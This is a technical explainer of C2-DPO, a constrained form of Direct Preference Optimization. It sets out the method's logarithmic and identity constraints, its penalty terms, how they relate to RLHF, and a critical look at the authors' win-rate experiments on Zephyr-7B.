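The theorems describe the direction in which probabilities move at each moment of training, but they don't give the final probabilities. The direction can change during a run, as it did in the single-token experiments. The theory also provides little information about which long responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how any given response's probability changes, but they find it hard to characterise in general which responses gain probability, or to tell in advance whether the displacement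 will be benign or catastrophic.

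## The C2-DPO constraints and how they work

Matching a label determines the margin between the two probabilities but not their level. C2-DPO adds a second equation for each pair, which ties that level to the reference model. Asadi and colleagues published the method in February 2025 as C-3DPO and renamed it in June. It penalizes changes in the pair's total rather than addressing the shared embeddings through which DPO can lower both probabilities.

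### The general constraint

C2-DPO applies a function $\varphi$ to each of the two probabilities and holds the sum of the results at its reference value:

$$\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\big)\;=\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\varphi\big(\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\big)$$

Asadi and colleagues prove that the constraint is enough to determine whether each response becomes more or less probable. Suppose $\varphi$ is monotonic, the label gives the rejected response a weight $\varepsilon$ below one half, and the model has zero loss (so it lies on the line of solutions) and satisfies the constraint. Then the preferred response is more probable than under the reference model, and the rejected response is less probable.

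The proof is by contradiction. Take an increasing $\varphi$, and let $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ again be each response's probability divided by its reference probability. On the line of solutions, $\rho_w$ is larger than $\rho_l$, because the label favours the preferred response.

Now suppose that the rejected response has not become less probable, so $\rho_l\ge 1$. Then $\rho_w>1$, so the preferred response's $\varphi$ value is above its reference value, and the rejected response's is at least equal to its own. Their sum exceeds the reference total, which contradicts the constraint. The rejected response must therefore have lost probability. Since its $\varphi$ value has fallen, the preferred response's must have risen to keep the total fixed, so the preferred response has gained probability. If $\varphi$ is decreasing, the inequalities between the $\varphi$ values reverse, and the argument still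 works.

The function has to be strictly monotonic. A constant function is weakly monotonic, but every model would satisfy the resulting constraint. A function that is flat over some range has the same problem for probabilities in that range. Asadi and colleagues use the logarithm and the identity, which are both strictly increasing.

The proof uses the zero-loss assumption only to show that $\rho_w$ is larger than $\rho_l$, meaning that the margin is positive. The result therefore holds at any point in training where the margin is positive and the constraint holds exactly, even if the loss is above zero. This matters for ordinary DPO because no model can match its hard labels perfectly.

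During training, C2-DPO replaces the constraint with a penalty, so the constraint is harder to satisfy exactly. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not necessarily raise the probability of the preferred response or lower that of the rejected one.

### The logarithmic version

With $\varphi(x)=\log x$, the constraint becomes

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)=\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)+\log\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)$$

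Moving everything to the left gives the pair sum, which must be zero. Writing $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the two log-ratios, $M$ for the margin and $S$ for the pair sum gives

$$\Delta_w=\frac{M+S}{2},\qquad \Delta_l=\frac{S-M}{2}$$

When $S=0$, the preferred response gains half the margin and the rejected response loses the other half, whatever their reference probabilities were.

The constraint also keeps the product of the two probabilities the same. In the example above, the reference probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, and the preferred response had to be 20 times as probable as the rejected one. The product is 0.0002, so the rejected response's probability must be $\sqrt{0.0002/20}\approx 0.0032$ and the preferred response's 20 times that, about 0.063. On the graph of the two probabilities, the constraint is a hyperbola that crosses the line of solutions exactly once.

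That crossing can lie outside the range of possible probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1 instead of 1, the required ratio was 20 billion, so the preferred response would need a probability of 2,000. No model can then both match the label and satisfy the constraint. Long responses leave more room because their reference probabilities are so small that their log probabilities can rise by many nats.

Hard labels use all of that room, since under the exact logarithmic constraint the margin can keep growing only if the preferred response becomes more probable. If the preferred response has a reference log-probability of −100, the margin can reach almost 200 nats, where the response's probability is nearly 1. The constraint thus rules out the degenerate optima in which both responses fall to zero probability. For a single pair, the remaining optimum is a model that produces the preferred response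 almost every time, although training normally stops long before reaching it.

### The identity version

With $\varphi(x)=x$, the pair keeps its total probability:

$$\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\pi_\theta(y_l|x)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)+\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)$$

In the example, the total is 0.03. A ratio of 20 splits it into 21 equal parts, one for the rejected response and 20 for the preferred one.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Total | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | Pair sum |
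|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic constraint | 0.063 | 0.0032 | 0.066 | 1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Identity constraint | 0.0286 | 0.0014 | 0.03 | 0.36 | −1.95 | −1.59 |

Both results have the same loss and the same margin of 2.30 nats. Under the logarithmic constraint, the pair's total probability more than doubles, and the extra 0.036 comes from the other responses. Under the identity constraint, the total probability of the other responses does not change, and the pair sum is negative even though the preferred response has become more probable.

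The preferred response can gain at most the rejected response's reference probability, here 0.01. Asadi and colleagues see this limit as an additional safeguard, since it prevents the model from putting all its probability on the preferred response. A solution also exists for every required ratio, because any total can be divided in any proportion.

Computing the constraint directly would fail for long responses. A single-precision number, with 32 bits, rounds to zero below about $e^{-103}$, and the average preferred response in the GPT-2 example started at $e^{-247}$. The total has to be computed from log-probabilities, for which Asadi and colleagues use an identity that holds for any positive $a$ and $b$:

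$$\log(a+b)=\log a-\log\sigma(\log a-\log b)$$

The identity follows from writing $a+b$ as $a$ divided by $a/(a+b)$. That fraction equals $1/(1+b/a)$, which is $\sigma(\log a-\log b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Taking logarithms gives $\log(a+b)=\log a-\log\sigma(\log a-\log b)$. With $a=\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ and $b=\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$, the right-hand side can be computed from the two log-probabilities alone, without using the tiny probabilities themselves.

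### Responses of realistic length

The two versions look fairly similar when the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, but they behave very differently at the scale of real responses. Suppose one response has a reference log-probability of −100 and the other −150, and the margin is 23 nats, which a label with odds of 10 to 1 requires at $\beta=0.1$.

| Reference log-probabilities | Constraint | Preferred after training | Rejected after training | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
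|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred −100, rejected −150 | Logarithmic | −88.5 | −161.5 | +11.5 | −11.5 |
| Preferred −100, rejected −150 | Identity | −100.0 | −173.0 | 0.0 | −23.0 |
| Preferred −150, rejected −100 | Logarithmic | −138.5 | −111.5 | +11.5 | −11.5 |
| Preferred −150, rejected −100 | Identity | −127.0 | −100.0 | +23.0 | 0.0 |

The logarithmic constraint splits the margin evenly between the two responses, whichever was likelier before training. The identity constraint keeps the likelier response almost fixed, so nearly all of the margin comes from the other one. This happens because the constraint holds the sum of the two probabilities fixed, and $e^{-100}$ is so much larger than $e^{-150}$ that it makes up practically the whole sum. The zeros in the table are rounded. The preferred response gains about $2\times10^{-22}$ nats in the second row, and the rejected response loses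 about $2\times10^{-12}$ nats in the last.

So the limit on the preferred response's gain can effectively prevent any gain, even though it sounds mild in terms of raw probability. A preferred response that starts out much likelier than the rejected one is stuck at its reference probability. One that starts out 50 nats behind can gain up to about 50 nats, at which point it accounts for nearly all of the pair's combined probability, and any further margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. Since each additional token lowers a response's probability, which of the two stays put will often depend on which is shorter, which has little to do with which is better.

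The proposition holds in every row of the table, though by as little as $10^{-22}$ nats. It also covers functions with quite different effects. For example, the reciprocal, $\varphi(x)=1/x$, is strictly decreasing, but its total depends almost entirely on the less likely response, so the constraint would hold that response nearly fixed. If the preferred response started at −100 and the rejected one at −150, the preferred response would rise to −77 and the rejected one would stay at −150. Because the proposition guarantees only direction, it allows almost any division of the margin between the two responses, and $\varphi$ has to be chosen on other grounds.

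### From constraints to penalties

To turn a constraint into something that gradient descent can use, Asadi and colleagues square the violation, multiply it by a weight $\lambda$ and add it to the DPO loss. For one pair, the logarithmic version is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta M)+\lambda S^2$$

The identity version penalises the change in the logarithm of the total:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta M)+\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}+\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)}\Big)-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\Big)\right)^2$$

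They also try the absolute value of the violation in place of its square, which makes four variants. The same penalties could go on top of other losses in the DPO family, such as IPO or conservative DPO. In code, the whole method takes a few lines:

```
# log-probabilities of whole responses:
#   w, l          under the model in training
#   ref_w, ref_l  under the reference model

loss = -logsigmoid(beta * ((w - ref_w) - (l - ref_l)))

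if version == "logarithmic":
    violation = (w - ref_w) + (l - ref_l)
else:  # identity
    total     = w - logsigmoid(w - l)
    ref_total = ref_w - logsigmoid(ref_w - ref_l)
    violation = total - ref_total

loss = loss + lam * violation**2    # or lam * abs(violation)
```

DPO already computes the four log-probabilities, so the penalty adds almost no cost.

With a penalty, the pair sum will usually differ from zero. Because $\Delta_w=(M+S)/2$, the preferred response stays above its reference probability as long as the pair sum has fallen by less than the margin has grown ($S>-M$). In the GPT-2 example at epoch 100, the margin was 42.3 and the pair sum was −108.9. If a penalty had held the pair sum at −40 with the same margin, the preferred response would still have gained a little probability, even though the pair sum was far from its target of zero.

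### What the squared penalty pushes on

The *pull* of a loss on a log-probability is the rate at which the loss falls as that log-probability rises. A positive pull pushes the response up. For the logarithmic version with a squared penalty, the pulls are

$$\text{preferred: }\ \beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)-2\lambda S\qquad\qquad \text{rejected: }\ -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)-2\lambda S$$

The DPO terms have opposite signs, but the penalty terms are identical because the penalty depends only on the pair sum, which both log-ratios enter in the same way. The penalty therefore pushes both log-ratios up equally when the pair sum is negative and down equally when it is positive.

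The penalty therefore doesn't distinguish displacement from harmless changes. In the earlier example, where the preferred response gains 1 nat and the rejected one loses 5, the penalty pushes up the probability of both responses. The push on the preferred response is no stronger than it would be if that response had lost probability.

The loss separates into a DPO term that depends only on the margin and a penalty that depends only on the pair sum. If training could adjust the two log-ratios independently, any positive $\lambda$ would be enough to keep the pair sum at zero, since the DPO term would not affect it. In a language model, however, the responses share parameters, so a step that increases the margin can also lower the pair sum. The size of $\lambda$ matters because the penalty has to counteract this decrease.

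The identity penalty instead divides its pull between the two responses according to their current shares of the pair's total probability. In the GPT-2 example, the preferred response starts an average of 11.7 nats ahead of the rejected one, which gives it more than 99.999% of the total. For such a pair, the penalty is approximately $\lambda\Delta_w^2$, so it holds the preferred response near its reference probability, resisting both gains and losses, and has almost no direct effect on the rejected one.

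If the rejected response is the likelier of the two, the penalty doesn't directly protect the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability falls from −150 to −155 while the rejected response's falls from −100 to −130. The margin is then large, at 25 nats. The penalty pushes the rejected response back up but does not correct the preferred response's loss of 5 nats. The exact constraint would rule out this outcome because the total probability of the two responses has shrunk by a factor of $e^{30}$, but training with a penalty can pass through it.

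### Is a weight of 0.0002 enough?

Asadi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0002 for all four variants and did not tune it separately for each. Whether this value is negligible depends on $\beta$, which the preprint does not state for these experiments, so the table uses three values of $\beta$. For each, it gives the pair sum at which the squared penalty's gradient is as large as DPO's, which is where $2\lambda|S|=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$.

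| $\beta$ | At the start (margin 0) | At a margin of 23 nats | At a margin of 42.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −12.5 | −11.1 | −9.9 |
| 0.1 | −125 | −22.8 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | −625 | −0.01 | about 0 |

At the common value of 0.1, the penalty starts out very weak. The pair sum would have to fall by 125 nats for the penalty to match DPO's initial pull. But DPO's pull shrinks as the margin grows, while the penalty's pull grows as the pair sum falls. Adding the penalty to the GPT-2 run at epoch 100 would give it a pull of 0.044, about 30 times DPO's 0.0014. The penalty term would be 2.37, compared with a DPO loss of 0.014.

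Past the point where the two are equal, the combined loss raises the probability of the rejected response. This need not reduce the margin, because the penalty also raises the probability of the preferred response.

Comparing the pulls directly still understates the penalty's effect on displacement, because of the shared parameters. Let $u$ and $v$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. If DPO pulls with strength $g$ and the penalty pushes both responses up with strength $q$, a small gradient step on this pair moves the parameters in the direction $g(u-v)+q(u+v)$. The preferred response's log-probability then changes in proportion to

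$$g\big(\|u\|^2-\langle u,v\rangle\big)+q\big(\|u\|^2+\langle u,v\rangle\big)$$

DPO lowers the preferred response's probability when $\langle u,v\rangle$ is larger than $\|u\|^2$. In those cases, the two DPO terms partly cancel, while the two penalty terms reinforce each other.

As an invented example, let $\|u\|^2=1$ and $\langle u,v\rangle=1.1$. DPO contributes $-0.1g$ and the penalty contributes $+2.1q$, so the preferred response's probability stops falling once $q$ reaches about 5% of $g$. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, this happens at a pair sum of about −6, not −125. A larger inner product requires a larger $q$, but $q$ never has to exceed $g$, because at $q=g$ the gradients of the rejected response cancel and the step goes in the direction $2gu$, which is ordinary training on the preferred response.

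The same condition roughly limits how long displacement can keep worsening. If the preferred response is below its reference probability, the pair sum must have fallen by more than the margin, so the penalty's pull is greater than $2\lambda M$. This exceeds DPO's pull once the margin reaches 23 nats at $\beta=0.1$, about 12 nats at $\beta=0.01$, or about 10 nats at $\beta=0.5$. Above these thresholds, the combined update for a single pair pushes the probability of any displaced preferred response back up.

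The thresholds are only a guide, because a real run involves many pairs whose updates interfere with one another, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter. Still, the thresholds suggest that 0.0002 is large enough to matter on long responses, although it allows some displacement early in training.

The penalty depends heavily on response length because it uses the log-probabilities of whole responses, without dividing by the number of tokens. Suppose every token in both responses loses 0.1 nats. For two responses of 30 tokens, the pair sum is −6 and the penalty is 0.007. For two responses of 300 tokens, the pair sum is −60 and the penalty is 0.72, which is a hundred times as large, and its gradient with respect to the pair sum is ten times as large. The same $\lambda$ therefore constrains long responses much more tightly than short ones.

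### The absolute-value penalty

Replacing $S^2$ with $|S|$ changes the pull from $2\lambda|S|$ to $\lambda$. The pull is still the same for both responses, but it no longer depends on how far the pair sum has moved. With the same $\lambda$, the absolute-value penalty pulls less strongly than the squared one when the pair sum is more than half a nat from zero. At a pair sum of −100, its pull is 1/200 as strong.

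| $\beta$ | DPO's pull at the start, as a multiple of the penalty's | Margin at which the pulls are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 389 nats |
| 0.1 | 250 | 62 nats |
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 16 nats |

In the invented example with $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response's probability would keep falling until the margin reached about 31 nats, assuming the inner products stayed the same. With the squared penalty, it would stop falling once the pair sum had dropped by about 6 nats. In the GPT-2 run at epoch 100, the absolute-value penalty would pull about a seventh as hard as DPO, while the squared penalty would pull 30 times as hard.

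The absolute-value penalty does have an advantage when the pair sum is close to its target of zero. The squared penalty's gradient shrinks there, so even a weak side effect of DPO keeps the sum slightly below zero. The absolute-value penalty's gradient stays the same size, so it can hold the sum at zero if $\lambda$ is large enough to overcome the side effect. A $\lambda$ of 0.0002 is often too small. A fair comparison would need a separate $\lambda$ for each penalty.

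The pseudocode in the preprint makes such comparisons harder still. Asadi and colleagues label the variants $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, which normally stand for the absolute value and the square. But the branches labelled $\ell_1$ compute the square and those labelled $\ell_2$ compute the absolute value, in both the logarithmic and the identity version. The June revision has the same swap. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the results reported for $\ell_1$ belong to the squared penalty and those for $\ell_2$ to the absolute-value penalty.

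## What the constraint means in terms of RLHF

C2-DPO adds its constraint directly to the DPO loss, without deriving it from an RLHF objective. Asadi and colleagues say the method has a "meaningful RLHF interpretation" because the logarithmic penalty keeps the two implicit rewards from both being large and negative. The penalty does have this effect, but the model that RLHF would produce usually violates the constraint, since both responses in a pair should sometimes gain or lose probability together.

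### Implicit rewards that sum to zero

The two implicit rewards of a pair, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$, add up to $\beta$ times the pair sum. With this substitution, Asadi and colleagues rewrite the squared logarithmic version as

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)+\frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}\,(\hat r_w+\hat r_l)^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to comparisons. The second term pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero. On this reading, training solves the RLHF problem as DPO does, but also discourages rewards that are large and have the same sign. Severe displacement produces large negative rewards for both responses.

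The term limits size only when the signs agree. Rewards of +50 and −50, for example, incur no penalty.

The identity version is harder to read this way. In terms of implicit rewards, its constraint is

$$\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)\,e^{\hat r_w/\beta}+\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)\,e^{\hat r_l/\beta}=\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)+\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)$$

The constraint still depends on the reference probabilities, so the same two rewards can satisfy it for one pair and violate it for another. This version has a fairly simple RLHF interpretation, which the three-response example below illustrates, although Asadi and colleagues say only that one is "subtle" to derive.

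### Two conditions on one constant

Preferences determine the rewards for a prompt only up to a constant. With a separate reward model, developers can choose that constant freely. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier RLHF work shifted rewards to average zero for each prompt, which does not change the best model. Making each pair of rewards sum to zero looks like another harmless shift.

In DPO it is not harmless, because the rewards are tied to the model's probabilities, which must sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues show that this selects a single reward function from each family of equivalent ones, namely the one for which $Z(x)=1$. If the true reward is $r$, the selected reward is $r-\beta\log Z(x)$, and the constant is used up. A zero sum then becomes a condition on the true rewards:

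$$\frac{r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)}{2}=\beta\log Z(x)$$

The condition compares the pair's rewards with those of everything else the reference model might have answered. The right-hand side is a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses, with extra weight on the high ones. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, close to the average when $\beta$ is large and to the maximum when $\beta$ is small. Adding 10 to every reward for the prompt raises both sides by 10, so the absolute level of the rewards does not affect the condition.

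The pair sum at the RLHF optimum is negative if the pair's mean reward is below this benchmark and positive if it is above. In the toy case used to derive DPO, the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, and the benchmark is $\log 5.33$, or 1.67. A and B have a mean reward of 0.5 and a pair sum of about −2.3. B and C have a mean reward of 2 and a pair sum of about +0.7.

The constraint causes a worse problem if a dataset compares all three responses with one another. Zero sums for A and B, B and C, and A and C together force all three implicit rewards to be zero, so a model that satisfied the constraint exactly could learn nothing from the comparisons. The same is true for every strictly monotonic $\varphi$, because the three pairwise totals determine the three individual values. With a penalty instead of an exact constraint, the model can trade off learning against conserving the totals. The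 problem does not arise in the binarized UltraFeedback data that Asadi and colleagues train on, which has only one pair per prompt.

### Why some decline is expected

The benchmark also shows what should happen to a typical pair. Suppose annotators compare two independent samples from the reference model. Calling one of them preferred does not change the sum of their rewards, so the expected sum is twice the expected implicit reward of a single sample. At the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$, this comes to

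$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r^*_w+\hat r^*_l\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\Big]=-2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

This is never positive, and it is zero only if the optimum equals the reference model, in which case RLHF had nothing to improve. (The KL divergence here averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over those of the model in training.)

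The average log-ratio falls because a logarithm drops more when a probability decreases than it rises when the same probability increases by the same amount. If two responses each start at a probability of 0.5 and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, both change by 0.4, but their log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51. Any shift away from the reference model's probabilities lowers the average logarithm in this way.

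A rough calculation suggests that the effect can be large enough to lower the probability of preferred responses too. Suppose the rewards of reference samples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and annotators always prefer the response with the higher reward. The expected pair sum at the optimum is then $-s^2/\beta^2$, which is −4 nats for $s=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. The better of two random samples has a reward about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, which adds 1.13 nats to its log-probability, but the normalising term subtracts 2. The preferred response therefore loses 0.87 nats on average when the RLHF problem is solved exactly. Under these assumptions, there is an average loss whenever $\beta$ is below about $0.89s$. The formula is less reliable for much smaller values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ it describes a model whose average reward is ten standard deviations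 above the reference average, and no real reward distribution is likely to be normal that far out.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of expectation in *From r to Q* to argue that falling likelihoods are a normal part of DPO. Their version is more general because it holds for any model $\pi$, not just the optimal one. The average implicit reward of reference samples is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi)$, which starts at zero and is negative once the model differs from the reference.

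They acknowledge that this concerns the average response, not specifically the preferred one. To extend it to preferred responses, they assume that the reference model was fine-tuned on those responses alone, which developers often do and which the original DPO paper recommends when no suitable fine-tuned model is available. Samples from such a model resemble the preferred responses, so the preferred responses should also lose log-probability on average. In their experiment, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined when the model had first been fine-tuned, even as the margin between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the preferred responses' implicit reward stayed above zero.

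This is a good reason not to follow the squared penalty in treating every negative pair sum as a fault. But it doesn't show that any particular decline is harmless, because the formula holds equally for a model that has improved and for one that now produces gibberish. The formula also describes fresh samples from the reference model, so a finite set of training responses can gain probability while the average over all reference samples falls. Fine-tuning on preferred responses doesn't seem to be necessary for displacement, since Razin and colleagues also observed it in models that had skipped that stage.

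The assumption about sampling matters too. The responses in UltraFeedback come from various other models, and the binarized version takes the highest-scoring of four as the preferred response. If those responses are much better than what the reference model usually writes, RLHF could well raise the probability of both responses in a pair, and the expected pair sum could be positive.

### One pair and one unseen answer

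A small example shows how the constraint affects the RLHF objective. A prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives the preferred one a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.2 and an unseen one 0.6. The preferred response has a reward of 1 and the rejected response 0, with $\beta=1$. The unseen response has a reward of 2 if it is good and −2 if it is bad. The last two columns of the table give the RLHF objective.

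| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Pair sum | Objective, good unseen | Objective, bad unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0 | 1.40 | −1.00 |
| Displaced | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.963 | −5.00 | 1.58 | −2.27 |
| Logarithmic constraint | 0.330 | 0.121 | 0.549 | 0 | 1.37 | −0.82 |
| Identity constraint | 0.292 | 0.108 | 0.600 | −0.24 | 1.45 | −0.95 |
| RLHF optimum, good unseen | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.856 | −2.29 | 1.64 | |
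| RLHF optimum, bad unseen | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.098 | +1.39 | | −0.19 |

The displaced model is the optimum of the in-sample objective when the unseen response is good. Every model in the table except the reference has a margin of 1, the true reward gap, and therefore the same DPO loss. The comparison contains no information about whether the unseen response is good or bad, so the same displaced model is possible in both cases.

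When the unseen response is good, displacement is mostly an improvement. The displaced model scores 1.58, close to the best possible 1.64. The model trained with the logarithmic constraint scores 1.37, slightly below the untrained reference model's 1.40, because raising the preferred response by its half of the margin takes about 0.05 of probability away from the best response.

With a bad unseen response, the displaced model falls to −2.27, far below the reference model, while the constrained model falls only to −0.82. The optimum is still much higher, at −0.19. There, the rejected response also gains probability, from 0.20 to 0.24, because it is much better than the unseen response, though worse than the preferred one. A zero pair sum does not allow both the preferred and rejected responses to gain probability.

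The pattern becomes clearer when the objective is written in terms of the total probability of the pair, $p$. Any model with the correct margin divides that total between the two responses in the same proportion as the optimum does. It can differ from the optimum only in the total itself, and its objective is

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\left(p\log\frac{p}{p^*}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}\right)$$

where $p^*$ is the pair's total at the optimum. Here $p^*$ is 0.14 if the unseen response is good and 0.90 if it is bad. The logarithmic constraint sets $p$ to 0.45 in both cases and the identity constraint sets it to 0.40. The displaced model has 0.04. None of these totals depends on the quality of the unseen response.

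The good case also suggests that a penalty that allowed some decline in the pair sum could do better than either the displaced model or an exact constraint. The best pair sum there is −2.29, between the displaced model's −5 and the zero that the constraint requires.

Hard labels push the margin past the true reward gap, so it is generous to assume that training matches the true margin. In a related result, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if the best RLHF model itself favours the response that people preferred. Otherwise, a model with a slightly larger margin has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum. Controlling the pair sum does not fix an error in the margin.

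### What the identity version solves

The identity constraint improves on the reference model by 0.05 in both cases because here it gives the best RLHF solution possible when training can move probability only between the two responses in the pair. That solution keeps the pair's total probability fixed and chooses the margin that matches the reward gap. It can never be worse than the reference model, whatever the unseen responses are like, because leaving every probability unchanged is also allowed. The logarithmic constraint has no such guarantee, as the good case shows.

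*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* derives a penalty closely related to the identity penalty in a different way. It argues that because a language model's probabilities always sum to one, the partition function $Z$ should stay at 1 during training, and it uses the pair's total probability as a substitute for $Z$. In the paper's example, three responses start with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the preference data ranks the second above the first. Keeping the total of these two fixed leaves the third at 0.3.

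A model's probabilities do sum to one, but that doesn't determine how large the pair's total should be. The displaced model's probabilities also sum to one, as do those of the two RLHF optima, whose pair totals are 0.14 and 0.90. The paper argues more persuasively that a comparison contains no information about unseen responses, so training should change their probabilities as little as possible. This fits the restricted RLHF problem, but the match is only approximate for the penalty the paper finally uses. To reduce the influence of length, that penalty replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the sum of two such means is not the probability of producing one of the two responses.

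### When the constraint protects and when it costs

For a fixed model, the objective is linear in the reward of the unseen response. The displaced model achieves a higher objective than the model trained with the logarithmic constraint only if that reward is above 1.49, about half a unit more than the reward of the preferred response. If the unseen response is known only to have a reward of either 2 or −2, the displaced model has the higher expected objective only when the probability of 2 exceeds 87%.

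The displacement in this example is severe, which makes the constraint look more favorable than it would for smaller declines. A model that reduced the pair's total to 0.14 would outperform the constrained model only if the unseen reward exceeded 1.12. For a very slight reduction, the unseen reward would only have to exceed 0.41, which is less than the preferred response's reward. An exact constraint therefore forbids small declines that would often help as well as large ones that would usually hurt.

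Real responses are also much less probable than those in the example. When they are long, almost all probability lies on unseen text before and after training, whatever the constraint. Changes in the pair's own probabilities therefore have practically no effect on the RLHF objective. The log-ratios matter because they indicate how training changes the probabilities of similar responses through the shared parameters. Whether a constraint helps depends on how responses like those in the pair compare with the ones that would replace them.

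Limiting the fall in the pair sum is most useful when both responses are already close to the best available. The benchmark $\beta\log Z$ can't exceed the highest possible reward, which limits how far RLHF itself would lower a pair's log-probabilities. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example of a pair with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF optimum could lower the pair sum by at most 1.4 nats, and the preferred response's log-probability by at most 0.5. Any larger fall departs from RLHF, and the freed probability can go to an answer that is at best slightly better. Lan also shows a model that gives high-reward answers to a prompt before DPO-style training and verbose, low-reward ones afterwards. This is only one example, but a limit on the pair sum is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

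For a pair with rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, the corresponding limit is 17 nats. Much better answers than these two may exist, and holding the pair near its reference probability can keep the model from moving towards them. In the first version of the preprint, Asadi and colleagues reported that raising the preferred response's probability did not always produce the best model, and that the best performance usually came with higher probabilities for some unseen answers.

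## How C2-DPO performed in its authors' tests

Whether holding the pair sum near zero helps depends on which answers would otherwise gain the probability, and we can't determine that from theory for a real dataset. Asadi and colleagues trained three models on two datasets and concluded that C2-DPO improves on DPO for all three. Both preprints present the results as charts, with no win rates or scores in the text, so readers can tell the direction of each result more easily than its size. The abstract of the 2026 journal version repeats the claim of "practical improvements" over DPO word for word.

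### Four variants against DPO

The main experiment started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers to follow instructions. The preference data came from UltraFeedback Binarized, which has about 64,000 prompts. Of the four answers to each prompt, the preferred response is the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three. The team trained the model for one pass over the data with ordinary DPO and with each of the four C2-DPO variants, which combine a logarithmic or identity constraint with a squared or absolute-value penalty.

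They then took 200 prompts from the held-out test set, generated answers with the DPO model and a C2-DPO model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from October 2024, which answer was more helpful. Claude had to compare the answers in one sentence and then choose one, with no option for a tie. The team averaged the win rates over 10 random seeds. All four C2-DPO variants beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best.

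With only 200 prompts, two equally good models would produce a win rate between about 43% and 57% in 95% of single-seed tests. Averaging over 10 seeds narrows that range by an unknown amount, because every seed uses the same prompts. If the outcomes on each prompt were independent across seeds, the range would shrink to between about 48% and 52%. If the same model won on a given prompt every time, the range would not shrink at all. A win rate of 55% could therefore be convincing evidence that one model is better, or it could easily be due to chance.

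The seeds also seem to change only the sampling of answers. In a related test, Asadi and colleagues describe 10 "inference runs" from the same checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training). Retraining a model with the data in a different order can change its quality somewhat, and resampling answers doesn't reveal that variation. The four wins over DPO are also weaker evidence than four independent experiments, because all four variants were apparently compared with the same DPO model. If a poor choice of $\beta$ had weakened that model, every variant would have benefited.

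The overall advantage over DPO is somewhat more credible because the team used one untuned $\lambda$ for all four variants instead of picking the best of many settings for each. They don't explain how they chose the value, 0.0002. In the February preprint, they suggest that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each variant might widen the gap.

Using the same $\lambda$ for all four penalties makes the ranking of the variants hard to interpret, because it gives the penalties very different strengths. The logarithmic variants may have ranked higher because their constraint is better, or because 0.0002 suits them. The swapped labels in the pseudocode also make it unclear which results belong to the squared penalty.

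### Wins against the dataset's own answers

Asadi and colleagues also compared each trained model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset, again using Claude as the judge. They sampled answers of up to 1,000 tokens at several checkpoints during the single pass of training and repeated this 10 times. They plot the win rate at each checkpoint and the mean and standard error over all checkpoints and runs.

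This test doesn't depend on the DPO model as an opponent, and the curves can show whether an advantage persists through training. The average over checkpoints is less useful because it favors a method that improves quickly, even if DPO catches up by the end. Its standard error is also probably too small, because successive checkpoints come from the same training run and resemble each other.

The judge may have biased both tests, because language models that grade answers tend to rate longer ones higher. Asadi and colleagues report neither the length of the answers nor a win rate corrected for it. C2-DPO's penalty grows with response length, so it could plausibly change how long the trained model's answers are. The measured advantage might therefore be too large if C2-DPO made answers longer, or too small if it made them shorter.

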